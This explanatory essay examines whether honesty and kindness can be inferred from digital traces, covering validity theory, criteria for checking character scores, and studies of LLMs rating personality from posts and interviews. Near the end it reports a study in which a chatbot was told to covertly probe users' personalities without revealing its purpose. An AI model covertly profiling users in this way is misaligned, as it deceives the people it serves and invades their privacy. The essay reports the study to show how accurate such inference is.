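# Can moral character be validly inferred from digital traces?

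## Moral character, digital traces and what a valid inference requires

Inferring moral character from digital traces means estimating how honest, fair or kind a person is from the records they leave when using devices and online services, such as posts, likes, location logs and chatbot conversations. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) dates the first attempts to infer psychological characteristics from digital records to about 2005. Much of this work concerns general personality traits, and a smaller part concerns moral traits. Companies sell such estimates to employers and parents.

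In 2018, Drew Harwell's *Wanted* reports, Jessie Battaglia, a mother near Los Angeles, was looking for a babysitter for her one-year-old son. She wanted to know more than she could learn from a criminal-background check, other parents' comments and an interview. She turned to Predictim, an online service that charged $24.99 to scan a candidate's social media posts (Privacy International, *Predictim offers US parents risk analysis of babysitters*). It rated the 24-year-old candidate at very low risk of drug abuse, but gave her 2 out of 5 for bullying, harassment, being "disrespectful" and having a "bad attitude", without explaining why. Battaglia had believed the sitter was trustworthy but began to doubt it. "Social media shows a person's character," she said, and she wondered why the score was a 2 and not a 1.

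A parent can now put the same question to a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, by pasting in the posts. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes researchers who asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate people from their Facebook updates on the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model will produce an answer, but how much the parent should rely on it depends on what they mean by character and trust, what posts record, and how the answer has been checked.

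### Character and trustworthiness

Moral character is a person's lasting dispositions to act well or badly towards others, such as honesty, fairness and kindness. The handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025) treats it as the moral dimension of personality, which includes thoughts, desires and emotions as well as acts. *Moral character*, an essay on conduct at work, divides it into considering other people's interests, regulating one's behaviour when a short-term gain has bad consequences later, and wanting to be a moral person.

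Much of personality, such as how extraverted or shy someone is, has no moral content. Anyone who reads text for signs of character can easily mistake friendliness for goodness. In research that the handbook chapter describes, people rated 170 traits for their usefulness in judging morality, warmth and ability. They rated traits such as honest and principled as useful mainly for judging morality, sociable and funny mainly for warmth, and kind, humble and cooperative for both. A model that responds to cheerful, chatty prose could therefore produce a score that reflects sociability but is mistaken for a measure of kindness.

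Character also differs from several things that leave many digital traces. Reputation is what other people believe about someone, which may be wrong or out of date. Moral opinions are views about what is right. A post condemning tax fraud expresses such an opinion but doesn't show whether the person who wrote it files honest tax returns. Creditworthiness is the likelihood that a borrower will repay, which depends on income and luck as well as honesty.

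Battaglia's question, though, was whether she could leave her son with this woman, and good character would not settle that. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in a model of trust for organisations, divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, which can vary independently. Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is how much someone wants to do good to the person relying on them, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person relying on them finds acceptable.

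Trustworthiness on this account is relative to a task. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, a technician may deserve trust to do an analysis but not to deal with an important customer. Similarly, a babysitter needs to know what to do when a one-year-old chokes, and a conscientious, gentle person may not know. Benevolence is also relative to people, as in Mayer and colleagues' example of a mentor's attachment to a protégé. Warmth towards friends online is therefore only indirect evidence of warmth towards a stranger's child. At best, a character score is evidence about benevolence and integrity rather than ability.

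Predicting someone's behaviour also doesn't establish that they are trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Subordinates can predict the punishment perfectly, and this makes them less willing to risk speaking up. Good behaviour may also be predictable because of an outside cause, as when a babysitter is patient only while a camera is running.

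### What digital traces record

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a framework for errors in research on online platforms, divides traces into content that users create and records of what users do with content, such as liking, viewing or downloading it. People usually leave both without knowing that a researcher will look. Traces are attractive because they let an observer see behaviour instead of a self-description, but the observer does not control what prompted the behaviour. A questionnaire puts the same items to everyone, whereas one person's posts may be prompted by a bereavement and another's by a football season.

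| Trace | What it records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts and comments | What someone chose to publish, and when | Private conduct; irony; anything the author kept from that audience |
| Likes, follows and views | Contact with a page, person or item | The reason: agreement, courtesy, curiosity or a slip of the thumb |
| Private messages | Wording, timing, and who wrote to whom | Talk in person or on other apps; how the recipient took it |
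| Phone logs and sensors | Location, movement, calls, use of apps | The purpose of the journey or the call |
| Payments | Amount, date and payee | Cash; motive; whom the purchase was for |
| Chatbot conversations | Questions, drafts and instructions | Whether the request was sincere, hypothetical or on someone else's behalf; what the person did next |

An account also does not always represent a person. Sen and colleagues point out that organisations and automated programs run accounts too, and that some traces, such as a single purchase in an online shop, may not be linked to any account.

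Richer traces fill some of the gaps in the table. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) used ten LLMs to predict how 80 adolescents had answered eight questionnaires, based on their private Instagram archives, which held about 2.41 million messages. All the participants had a history of depression or of suicidal thoughts and behaviours. The models did better on matters that show in an exchange, such as discrimination or bad experiences with peers, and worse on how participants perceived their own lives. Supportive messages from friends showed only that someone had offered support, but the models frequently predicted from them that the participant felt supported, even where the participant's answers indicated otherwise.

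Character may be easier to infer than felt support in one respect, because it shows in what people do. But a considerate message is evidence only that its writer was considerate to one recipient on one day. Kindness as a disposition also includes what the writer does when being kind requires a sacrifice and nobody will know. People also take care not to record their dishonest acts.

### Reading the numbers

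A character score is a model's numerical estimate of a moral trait, computed from digital traces. To test it, researchers compare it with a criterion, meaning independent evidence of the trait or of conduct, such as a questionnaire or an observed act. They usually report the comparison as a correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures the strength of a linear relation. The square of r is the share of variance in the criterion that is linearly related to the score, so an r of 0.3 means 9%. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on the score then has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the criterion, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That improvement can be useful across thousands of people, but it is slight when judging one person, such as a babysitter.

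A model can have a small average error and still completely fail to tell people apart. If it gives everyone the average honesty score, it will seldom be far off, but its scores won't show who is honest. Ding and colleagues similarly found that predictions could be close to participants' reported levels and still fail to identify who reported more difficulty and who reported less.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. Novikov and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.67 to 0.85 between the scores of people who answer the same Big Five questionnaire twice, some weeks apart. Because of random error, under the standard theory of measurement, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A score and a criterion that each have a reliability of 0.7 can therefore correlate at 0.7 at most, even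 if they measure exactly the same trait. High reliability alone does not show that a score measures moral character, since a program that counts exclamation marks will also return the same total every time it reads the same posts.

Out-of-sample accuracy is accuracy on people whose data was not used to build the model. A model built from thousands of likes will pick up some that match its training group's honesty scores only by chance, and those matches disappear with new people. Novikov and colleagues reviewed 220 papers on predicting personality, and only 20% reported using separate data for training, tuning and final testing. Even separate sets can overlap. In a collection of 10,000 short video clips rated for the speakers' apparent personality, more than 80% of the clips set aside for tuning and testing came from videos that also supplied training clips, so a model could do well partly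 by recognising the speaker.

The base rate is the share of a population that has a given property. Suppose 2 babysitters in 100 would mistreat a child. A service that passed every candidate without reading any posts would be right 98 times in 100, but it would miss both of the babysitters who would mistreat a child. A claim of "98% accurate" therefore means little unless the buyer knows the base rate.

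### Validity belongs to an inference

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score, so a score can be valid only for a particular interpretation and use. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a hypothetical test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating in that situation, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore imagine further results. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all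 with social class or vocational aim. The positive correlations support the anxiety interpretation, and the near-zero ones count against ambition. Predictim likewise interpreted its score of 2 out of 5 as a measure of how disrespectful a person was, which a correlation with rude words in posts could not establish.

Messick extended the argument in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) to any method of observing and summarising people's behaviour, which includes analysing digital traces. He described two ways a score can go wrong, both present to some degree in every assessment. The measure may be too narrow and miss important parts of the trait, as a scan of posts misses how a babysitter behaves with a crying child. Or it may pick up something unrelated to the trait, such as swearing among friends or a habit of quoting song lyrics.

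Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Some specialists objected that this makes the concept cover too much. Messick answered that value judgements had always been part of what scores mean, which is hard to deny for character scores, since the labels are themselves terms of praise or blame. Shepard (2016) likewise defends the definition in the American professional standards for testing, which includes both interpretation and use in a single concept of validity. Whether or not consequences count as part of validity, a parent who means to act on a score needs evidence about that action as well as about the label.

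An honesty score should correlate with close acquaintances' reports of a person's honesty, and it should correlate less with extraversion, age or schooling. Without the second check, a measure of talkativeness could be mistaken for a measure of candour.

Predicting conduct is a harder test, because a model may reproduce people's self-descriptions without predicting what they do. The criterion here is an act, such as whether someone returns an overpayment or turns up for the children as promised. Cronbach and Meehl call the validity predictive when researchers collect the criterion after the score, and concurrent when they collect both at about the same time.

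A score's value also depends on how much it adds to what the user already knows. Messick asks for evidence that a score is relevant to the applied purpose and that its benefits justify its costs, and a score that repeats the references brings little benefit. In an invented example, references correlate 0.3 with a sitter's later conduct, a character score correlates 0.2 with it, and the two correlate 0.5 with each other. References alone then account for 9% of the variance in conduct, and adding the score raises this to 9.3%. Battaglia could already draw on a background check, parents' comments and an interview, so the relevant figure for her was how much the scan added to those.

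### Four claims behind every character judgement

Anyone who moves from a person's posts to "you can trust her" relies on four claims, whether or not they state them:

1. People differ in lasting ways in how honestly, fairly and kindly they act.
2. Those differences leave marks in the traces at hand.
3. A model can read the marks, including in people it has not met in training.
4. The reading is accurate enough for the decision at hand.

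Some philosophers have disputed the claim about lasting differences in moral character. If digital traces contain no signs of character, a better model will not help. Whether an inference is accurate enough depends on the stakes. A score too inaccurate to justify rejecting a babysitter may be good enough for choosing which of ten thousand comments a moderator reads first. The following sections examine each claim separately because evidence for one does not establish the next.

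The inference also weakens with each step. In a simple chain, where each step depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply. If honesty correlates 0.5 with signs of it in a person's posts, and a model's score correlates 0.8 with those signs, the score correlates 0.4 with honesty. If honesty in turn correlates 0.5 with conduct in a particular job, the score correlates 0.2 with that conduct, or 4% shared variance, even though each link was 0.5 or higher. Real traces may not form such a simple chain, and a score may predict conduct through something other than honesty, such as age or income. The score may then be useful for forecasting conduct, but it is no longer evidence of character.

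Cronbach and Meehl held that until there is evidence that a test is valid, a user has no justification for basing a final decision on it and may at most treat its results as suggestions to check against other evidence. By that rule, a parent could treat a score of 2 out of 5 as a reason to ask the sitter's references another question, but would need more than the score to turn her down.

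## Choosing the evidence of honesty and kindness that a score is tested against

No one can directly measure how honest or kind a person is, so anyone testing a character score has to compare it with a substitute. Four are available: people's descriptions of themselves, their acquaintances' descriptions of them, their behavior in experiments with money at stake, and employer or court records. The choice limits what a good result can show, because a score that matches people's self-descriptions may still fail to predict their conduct.

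### Questionnaires and the traits they measure

Most of the research relies on self-report. In *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of how personality relates to generosity and cooperation, and 95.9% of the results used people's descriptions of themselves. A questionnaire takes minutes, costs almost nothing, and lets people report private acts that nobody else knows about. In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) add that questions can cover motives, such as whether someone would steal if certain of getting away with it.

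Honesty-Humility is the questionnaire trait closest to everyday honesty. It is one of six traits in the HEXACO model of personality, and the other five are similar to the Big Five. According to *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating*, its originators, Ashton and Lee, define it as a tendency to be fair and genuine with others, and to cooperate even with people one could safely exploit. It has four parts: sincerity in personal relations, fairness (avoiding fraud and corruption), lack of interest in wealth and status, and modesty. The common short version of the questionnaire measures it with ten statements, and respondents rate how well each one describes them.

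Questionnaires use the name "agreeableness" for somewhat different things. In the Big Five, it means being warm, considerate and trusting, which seems a natural criterion for kindness, while in the HEXACO model it refers mainly to patience and forgiveness. A developer who reports that a score "predicts agreeableness" therefore needs to say which questionnaire measured it.

Other questionnaires measure bad character directly. The usual four traits are Machiavellianism (manipulating people), narcissism (feeling superior and entitled), psychopathy (lacking empathy and fear) and sadism (enjoying other people's suffering). People who are high on one tend to be high on the others. The dark factor of personality is what these traits have in common, a readiness to pursue one's own advantage at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so. It overlaps heavily with low Honesty-Humility.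 *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) cites a correlation of −0.80 between the dark factor and Honesty-Humility after allowing for measurement error. The two therefore share 64% of their variance, so testing a score against both is close to running the same test twice.

### Ratings by people who know the person

Friends, relatives and colleagues have watched a person for months or years and have less reason to flatter them than the person has to flatter themselves. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014) asked 173 students and local residents, and 493 of their acquaintances, to rate the students and residents on the same moral traits. The table gives the correlations between a person's self-rating and one acquaintance's rating, and between two acquaintances' ratings of the same person.

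| Trait | Self and one acquaintance | Two acquaintances |
|---|---|---|
| Overall moral character | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Honesty | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Compassion | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Fairness | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Temperance (self-restraint) | 0.42 | 0.35 |

People who know someone agree to some extent about that person's character, but they agree least about honesty. Sun and Schwitzgebel suggest that this is because an observer can notice a lie only by knowing the truth and realising that the person is misrepresenting it. Imprecise questions explain only part of the disagreement. The reliability of the honesty ratings was 0.52 for people rating themselves and 0.73 for acquaintances, which would still have allowed a correlation of about 0.62 between the two.

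These figures are a useful benchmark for digital traces. If a model's honesty scores correlate 0.20 with people's self-rated honesty, they match those self-ratings about as well as ratings from a single friend or relative do.

Averaging ratings from several acquaintances gives a better criterion because their individual errors partly cancel out. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.24, the standard formula for averaged ratings gives five raters a reliability of about 0.61. For honesty, where two raters' scores correlate at only 0.09, even ten raters reach only about 0.50. Recruiting that many is hard. Helzer and colleagues began with 263 people and offered acquaintances gift cards or entry into prize draws, but only 173 people had usable answers from at least two respondents, and the median number of acquaintances was two.

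Participants in this experiment nominated their own raters, and Sun and Schwitzgebel note that people tend to pick raters who think well of them. The ideal rater, they write, knows the person well but does not particularly like them. When a score is built from posts, an acquaintance who follows the account has read some of the posts used to compute it, so raters who know the person mainly offline are more independent.

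### Cheating tasks and money games

Experiments record how people act instead of relying on opinions about them. In a cheating task, participants can lie for gain, and the experimenter cannot prove any single lie. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, reviewed 565 experiments of this general kind, including coin-flip tasks, in which participants toss a coin in private and receive money if they report the winning side.

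Suppose 100 people toss a coin, heads pays €5, and 75 of them report heads. A fair coin would produce about 50. Assume that dishonest people report heads whatever they toss and that honest people report what they see. If *d* is the share of dishonest people and *p* is the chance of really winning, then the share of people who report a win is

*d* + (1 − *d*)*p*

If the reported share is 0.75 and *p* = 0.5, then *d* is 0.5, so 50 of the 100 people are dishonest. All 50 report heads, and so do the roughly 25 honest people who tossed heads. Someone who reported heads is therefore dishonest with a probability of 50 in 75, or two thirds. The probability that this person lied is only one third, because about half of the dishonest people tossed heads and had no need to lie.

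The task can thus estimate the rate of dishonesty in a large group while leaving considerable doubt about each member. It is designed this way because people lie less when an experimenter can see the true outcome. But the doubt also limits how accurate any character score can appear. In this example, a model that identified dishonest people perfectly would correlate only 0.58 with reports of heads. Heck and colleagues use a statistical model that accounts for honest people who win by luck, and they point out that ordinary methods underestimate the link between a trait and cheating.

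A reported win is stronger evidence of dishonesty when wins are rarer. If only one face of a die pays and half the group is dishonest, the probability that someone who reports a win is dishonest is six in seven, provided that people cheat just as readily when winning is unlikely.

Some tasks can show which participants made false claims. In the matrix task, participants look for pairs of numbers that add up to exactly 10 and then report how many they found. Some experimenters secretly code the worksheets so that they can match each claim to the work. Gerlach and colleagues caution that even then, a false claim may be a miscount. Without matching, a high claim may also reflect skill rather than cheating. In *It's the Situation and Your Disposition* (Markowitz and Levine, 2021), some of the 114 participants shredded their worksheets before reporting, while the others handed them in. Among those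 who handed them in, people lower in Honesty-Humility actually solved more puzzles (r = −0.40). A developer who treated high claims as a sign of cheating would have counted some of that work as dishonesty.

People can also lie in the laboratory for decent reasons. In *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness*, people high in Honesty-Humility sometimes misreported an outcome so that both players would receive equal payoffs, although this pattern did not fully repeat across the paper's three studies.

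To measure kindness, researchers use money games. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. In the trust game, the first player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Thielmann and colleagues compare the trust game to hiring a babysitter, where the parent is the first player and the sitter is the second. Games record an actual choice, but a person may keep the money because they need it. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study in which 47% of online workers gave financial need as their main reason for keeping a bonus instead of donating it.

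The studies that Heck and colleagues analysed typically involved payments of about €5, so each participant costs little, and the larger expense is the number of participants needed. Their simulations indicate that detecting or ruling out a small effect of a trait on cheating takes at least 3,200 people. A trace study with 200 people and one coin toss each can therefore easily miss a real but small relationship. Laboratory rates of dishonesty also do not carry over directly to daily life, as Gerlach and colleagues found more dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies.

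### Official and workplace records

Convictions, disciplinary files, audit results and payment records concern acts with real consequences, unlike a €5 coin-toss test. They also don't depend on anyone's opinion of the person, and some are very specific. Sun and Schwitzgebel contrast a vague rating of someone as "helpful" with transaction records showing $2,000 in charitable donations in a year.

The main weakness of misconduct records is that they cover only what somebody detected and wrote down. In an invented example, 10% of the workers in each of two warehouses steal. The first warehouse has cameras and catches 40% of its thieves, while the second has none and catches 10%. The records therefore list 4% of workers in the first warehouse and 1% in the second. A model trained to predict these records would rate workers in the first warehouse as four times as likely to steal, although the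 only difference is the cameras. A clean record doesn't prove honesty either, since about 9% of the workers without a record in the second warehouse have stolen.

Serious misconduct is also rare, so a record of it distinguishes very few people from everyone else. People take care to hide more common wrongs, such as underpaying tax, and Sun and Schwitzgebel warn that even trying to measure these may invade privacy. Reading a file takes little effort, but getting lawful access to it may be difficult, and finding what it omits requires audits or investigations.

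*Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* cites findings that people who score high on Honesty-Humility questionnaires engage in less workplace delinquency. These findings are evidence about recorded conduct only if the delinquency data came from employers' files rather than from employees' own answers.

### How well questionnaires predict conduct

If questionnaires predicted conduct closely, a developer could test a score against questionnaires alone. Heck and colleagues examined how well they predict honesty by reanalysing 16 studies with 5,002 responses to coin, die and similar tasks. They estimated that about 26% of people were willing to cheat. The odds of being dishonest roughly doubled with each standard deviation (a common unit of spread) lower that a person scored on the Honesty-Humility questionnaire scale. The estimated share of dishonest people was 38.1% at one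 standard deviation below the average and 14.8% at one standard deviation above it.

The difference between the groups is large, but most people in the low group were also honest. The estimated chance of cheating rose above 50% only near two standard deviations below the average, where it was 53.6%. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of people score lower than that.

The link does not seem to be circular, even though some of the questions concern theft and bribery. Modesty, which has nothing to do with theft, predicted cheating about as well as the fairness questions did. Big Five agreeableness also predicted less cheating, but more weakly, and it added nothing once Honesty-Humility was in the model.

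In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024) repeated the comparison with 1,916 people, whom they tested twice, about five weeks apart, with money at stake. Several of the six agreeableness scales they used predicted dishonesty, but none added anything to what Honesty-Humility already predicted. The dark traits all went with more cheating, almost entirely because of the dark factor they share, though narcissism predicted slightly more than the dark factor did. Self-control was unrelated to cheating. The Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025) reports that people who lied once were likely to lie again in similar situations, so these tasks measure more than a passing mood.

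The results for kindness are weaker. In the games that Thielmann and colleagues reviewed, generous or cooperative behaviour correlated 0.20 with Honesty-Humility, 0.12 with Big Five agreeableness and −0.18 with sadism, after correction for unreliable measurement. The highest correlation, 0.26, was with social value orientation, a person's preference about how to divide resources with others. Dividing resources in this way closely resembles what the games involve.

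Honesty-Humility predicts conduct best when a person can exploit someone else. The average hides this pattern, which matters for choosing a criterion. The trait correlated 0.26 with giving in the dictator game, where one player can exploit the other freely, and 0.22 with returning money in the trust game, where a player has been trusted, as a babysitter is. It correlated only 0.02 with accepting or refusing another player's offer, where there is nobody to exploit.

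If a model's score correlates 0.4 with questionnaire ratings of Honesty-Humility, and those ratings correlate about 0.2 with generosity in a game, the score should correlate only about 0.08 with that generosity, the product of the two, provided it has no other connection with generosity. A score can therefore match a questionnaire fairly well and still have almost no ability to predict a kind act.

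### Whether dishonest people lie on honesty questionnaires

The obvious objection to self-report is that a dishonest person will claim to be honest, and there is evidence that some do. Sun and Schwitzgebel describe a study in which prisoners rated themselves as more moral, kind and trustworthy than the average member of the community. In another study, people who answered the HEXACO questionnaire as part of a job application scored half a standard deviation higher on sincerity and 0.86 standard deviations higher on fairness than research volunteers.

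Heck and colleagues found, though, that self-rated honesty predicts cheating, which it would not do if such lying were general in research studies. The link was no weaker in the half of the studies where at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the task, so participants were not merely trying to be consistent with answers they had just given. Many people who are willing to cheat for €5 are apparently also willing to admit, in a confidential survey, that they are greedy or would bend rules.

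Acquaintances provide a separate check because they have no need to protect the person's self-image. Their ratings agree modestly with self-ratings. This could be because acquaintances only repeat what the person has told them, or because they share a general liking for the person. Helzer and colleagues found that the agreement hardly changed when they allowed for how much raters liked the person. They also argue that if self-promotion explained the agreement, it should be highest on the most desirable qualities, but it was lower on those. Cohen, Panter and colleagues (2013), in *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, found that people project their own level of morality onto those they know well, but that agreement on Honesty-Humility remained after allowing for this.

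So the objection holds for questionnaires that decide who gets a job, but not for confidential research questionnaires. Adding a "lie scale", a set of questions meant to expose people who present themselves too favourably, does not solve the problem, because Hilbig and colleagues found such scales unrelated to actual cheating. A developer can reasonably test a score against honesty answers that volunteers gave in confidence, but should not use answers that applicants gave to an employer.

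### Matching the criterion to the decision

A developer should test a score against the conduct that the decision depends on, in the setting where the score will be used. Evidence of that conduct should be collected in the same way for everyone and without using the digital traces. Where this is impossible, the developer should use the closest substitute and claim only what it supports.

| Purpose of the score | Best criterion | Weaker substitute |
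|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether posts contain signs of honesty | Confidential Honesty-Humility answers together with the average of several acquaintances | Self-report alone |
| Hiring for a job that involves handling cash | Later losses, found by audits that check all staff equally | Cheating tasks with several thousand people |
| Choosing a babysitter | Later reports from families on punctuality, patience and care, all on the same form | Ratings by parents who employed the sitter before |
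| Deciding which comments a moderator reads first | Moderators' judgements of the comments | Users' complaints about the comments |

The last purpose needs no evidence of character, because the decision is about the comments, not the people who wrote them. Employers also have integrity tests, which are questionnaires designed for hiring, and a trace score would have to improve on them.

A narrower question usually makes it easier to find a criterion. Sun and Schwitzgebel observe that someone who is hiring probably cares less about a candidate's overall goodness than about whether that person will be compassionate to patients or co-workers. Patients can report on how compassionately a nurse treats them, but no one can give a complete account of the nurse's moral life. If a developer has only self-reports, the accurate name for the output is a predicted self-description. A parent who reads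 "predicted self-description of kindness: 2 out of 5" is less likely to mistake it for a finding about how the babysitter treats children.

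## Turning posts, likes and chats into a personality score

Once a developer has chosen a criterion, they must turn a person's traces into a score that tracks it. In most published work, researchers predict the Big Five personality traits. Only agreeableness comes close to a moral trait, but the results show how accurate such scores are for traits that researchers know well. A developer can train a model on data from people who have supplied both their traces and their questionnaire answers, or ask an LLM to rate the text.

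### Training a model on traces and questionnaire answers

*Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Researchers recruit Facebook users, give them a Big Five questionnaire and get permission to download their data. Software then converts the data into features, which are numbers that describe every person in the same way. For likes, this produces a large table with one row per person and one column per page, with a 1 if the person liked the page and a 0 if they didn't.

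Text takes more work to process. A researcher can list words in advance, such as words for anger, and count how often each person uses them. Software can also find topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together, and measure how much each person writes about each one. A newer option is to have a language model turn each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Developers often add counts of friends and posts, features of photos, and the person's age and sex.

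A regression then gives each feature a weight, and a person's predicted score is a constant plus the weighted sum of their features. Ordinary regression picks the weights that make the squared errors in the training group as small as possible. With more features than people, it can usually fit the training scores perfectly, even if the scores are random. Penalised regression prevents this by adding a cost for large weights. In the common version called ridge regression, the software minimises

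Σᵢ (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² + *λ* Σⱼ *bⱼ*²

where *yᵢ* is person *i*'s questionnaire score, *ŷᵢ* is the predicted score, *bⱼ* is the weight of feature *j*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose four people liked the page of a small animal shelter, and they average one point above the mean in agreeableness. If that page were the only predictor, ordinary regression would add a full point to the predicted score of anyone who liked it. With *λ* = 20, ridge regression would add only 4/(4 + 20), or 0.17. If 400 people with the same average had liked the page, it would add 400/420, or 0.95. The penalty shrinks patterns more when they depend on only a few people, and these are the patterns most likely to be accidental.

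The last step is to test the model on people whose data wasn't used in training. Researchers may set aside one group, or they may divide everyone into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. They should choose *λ* by comparing results on a separate tuning group, and use the test group only at the end.

### What Facebook data achieved

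Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel brought this approach to wide attention in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). According to figures Marengo and Montag collected, the study used likes from about 54,000 people, and the correlations between its predictions and questionnaire scores ranged from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness, with agreeableness at 0.30.

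Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) found that predictions from likes came closer to people's self-ratings than the judgements of their friends and relatives did. Using self-ratings as the criterion favoured the model, because the researchers had trained it to reproduce self-descriptions, whereas friends describe what they have seen. If a man calls himself considerate and his friend disagrees, the comparison counts the friend as wrong, even if the friend is right. The study therefore shows that likes can predict how people describe themselves better than acquaintances' ratings can, but it does not show that the model describes people more accurately than their friends do, and it did not concern honesty.

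Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, report more modest results. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), cited in Panfilova and Turdakov's *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (2024), found correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Some of the studies they pooled only correlated a trait with a single kind of activity and built no predictive model. Marengo and Montag therefore limited their meta-analysis to 23 Facebook studies that built predictive models, and found an average correlation of 0.34.

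An r of 0.34 means that the predictions account for about 12% of the variance in questionnaire scores. Marengo and Montag compare this with the correlation of about 0.75 between short Big Five questionnaires that measure the same trait, and conclude that the predictions may be useful for groups but are too inaccurate for assessing individuals. The 0.34 may be slightly too high, because Marengo and Montag took the best model for each trait from each study. The evidence is also limited because 17 of the 23 studies used the same Facebook dataset, myPersonality. Accuracy was higher where researchers combined several kinds of trace or included demographic facts such as age and sex. A model that relies on those facts partly predicts the average for a person's group, so its prediction will be misleading if it assigns the person to the wrong group.

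### Asking a language model for a rating

An LLM can score personality without a training group. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025), Marengo, Montag and Settanni showed LLMs a year of one person's Facebook activity at a time and asked them to rate that person from 1 to 7 on each trait. The prompt described each trait with adjectives, such as "talkative" for high extraversion, but included no example posts with correct scores, a method called zero-shot prompting. They ran each prompt ten times and averaged the ratings, because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt.

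Asking a large language model to rate someone's personality from their posts can come close to using a model trained for the task. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate people from their Facebook status updates. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with self-reports, ranging from 0.22 to 0.33 for individual traits.

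Marengo and colleagues got lower figures when GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated two years of posts from 1,214 Italian users, mostly young women. The combined ratings correlated with self-reports at between 0.13 (neuroticism) and 0.23 (extraversion). The researchers had statistically removed the influence of age and sex, so the models could not raise these correlations by identifying a user as a young woman and giving her scores typical of that group. The questionnaire was also crude, with only two questions per trait.

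Longer and more personal text does not always help. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, took 555 interviews about people's recent experiences and ways of coping, averaging almost 3,000 words, and analysed the 518 with complete questionnaires. Four LLMs rated each person's personality. Their ratings' highest correlation with questionnaire scores was 0.25 for a whole trait, conscientiousness, and 0.27 for a single statement, "tends to be lazy". Telling the models to reason step by step before rating did not consistently improve the results.

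The researchers may have lost some accuracy when they prepared the transcripts. They removed punctuation and common English words, and their software's standard list of such words includes "I" and "not", so "I am not lazy" could have reached the model as "lazy". This probably doesn't fully explain the weak results, though. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the same interviews in conversational form, including the interviewer's questions, and its correlations still ranged only from −0.09 to 0.16.

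Another reason may be that the interviews dealt with particular events. One participant, who rated their own extraversion at 2.0 out of 5, described a week full of recruitment events and outings with friends. A model rated this person's extraversion at 4.5, treating an unusually busy week as a lasting trait.

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Seven commercial LLMs rated people's personalities from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Their ratings agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, other people's ratings and purpose-built models typically do. Averaging the ratings across the LLMs produced the closest agreement. Diaries cover several days and let people choose what to talk about, which may give a model more evidence of what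 is usual for them. But people recorded these diaries for researchers, so the result may not apply to posts that a parent or employer finds online.

### Accuracy from chatbot conversations

How well a chatbot can infer personality depends heavily on what it asks. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot, without telling them the purpose. They instructed the chatbot to find out some participants' Big Five traits without revealing that it was doing so, to get to know others in a general way, and to act as an ordinary helpful assistant for the rest. GPT-4 then rated the participants' personalities from the transcripts, and the participants filled in a 60-question personality questionnaire.

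The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot probed for personality, 0.22 when it tried to get acquainted and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. Participants found the probing conversations about as natural and pleasant as the getting-acquainted ones, so users may not notice that a chatbot is assessing them.

The figure for the ordinary assistant is the most relevant to existing chat logs, and it is low. If scores follow a bell curve, someone the model places in the top half on a trait has about a 54% chance of belonging there. But fifteen messages is a short record, and the participants used the chatbot because researchers had asked them to.

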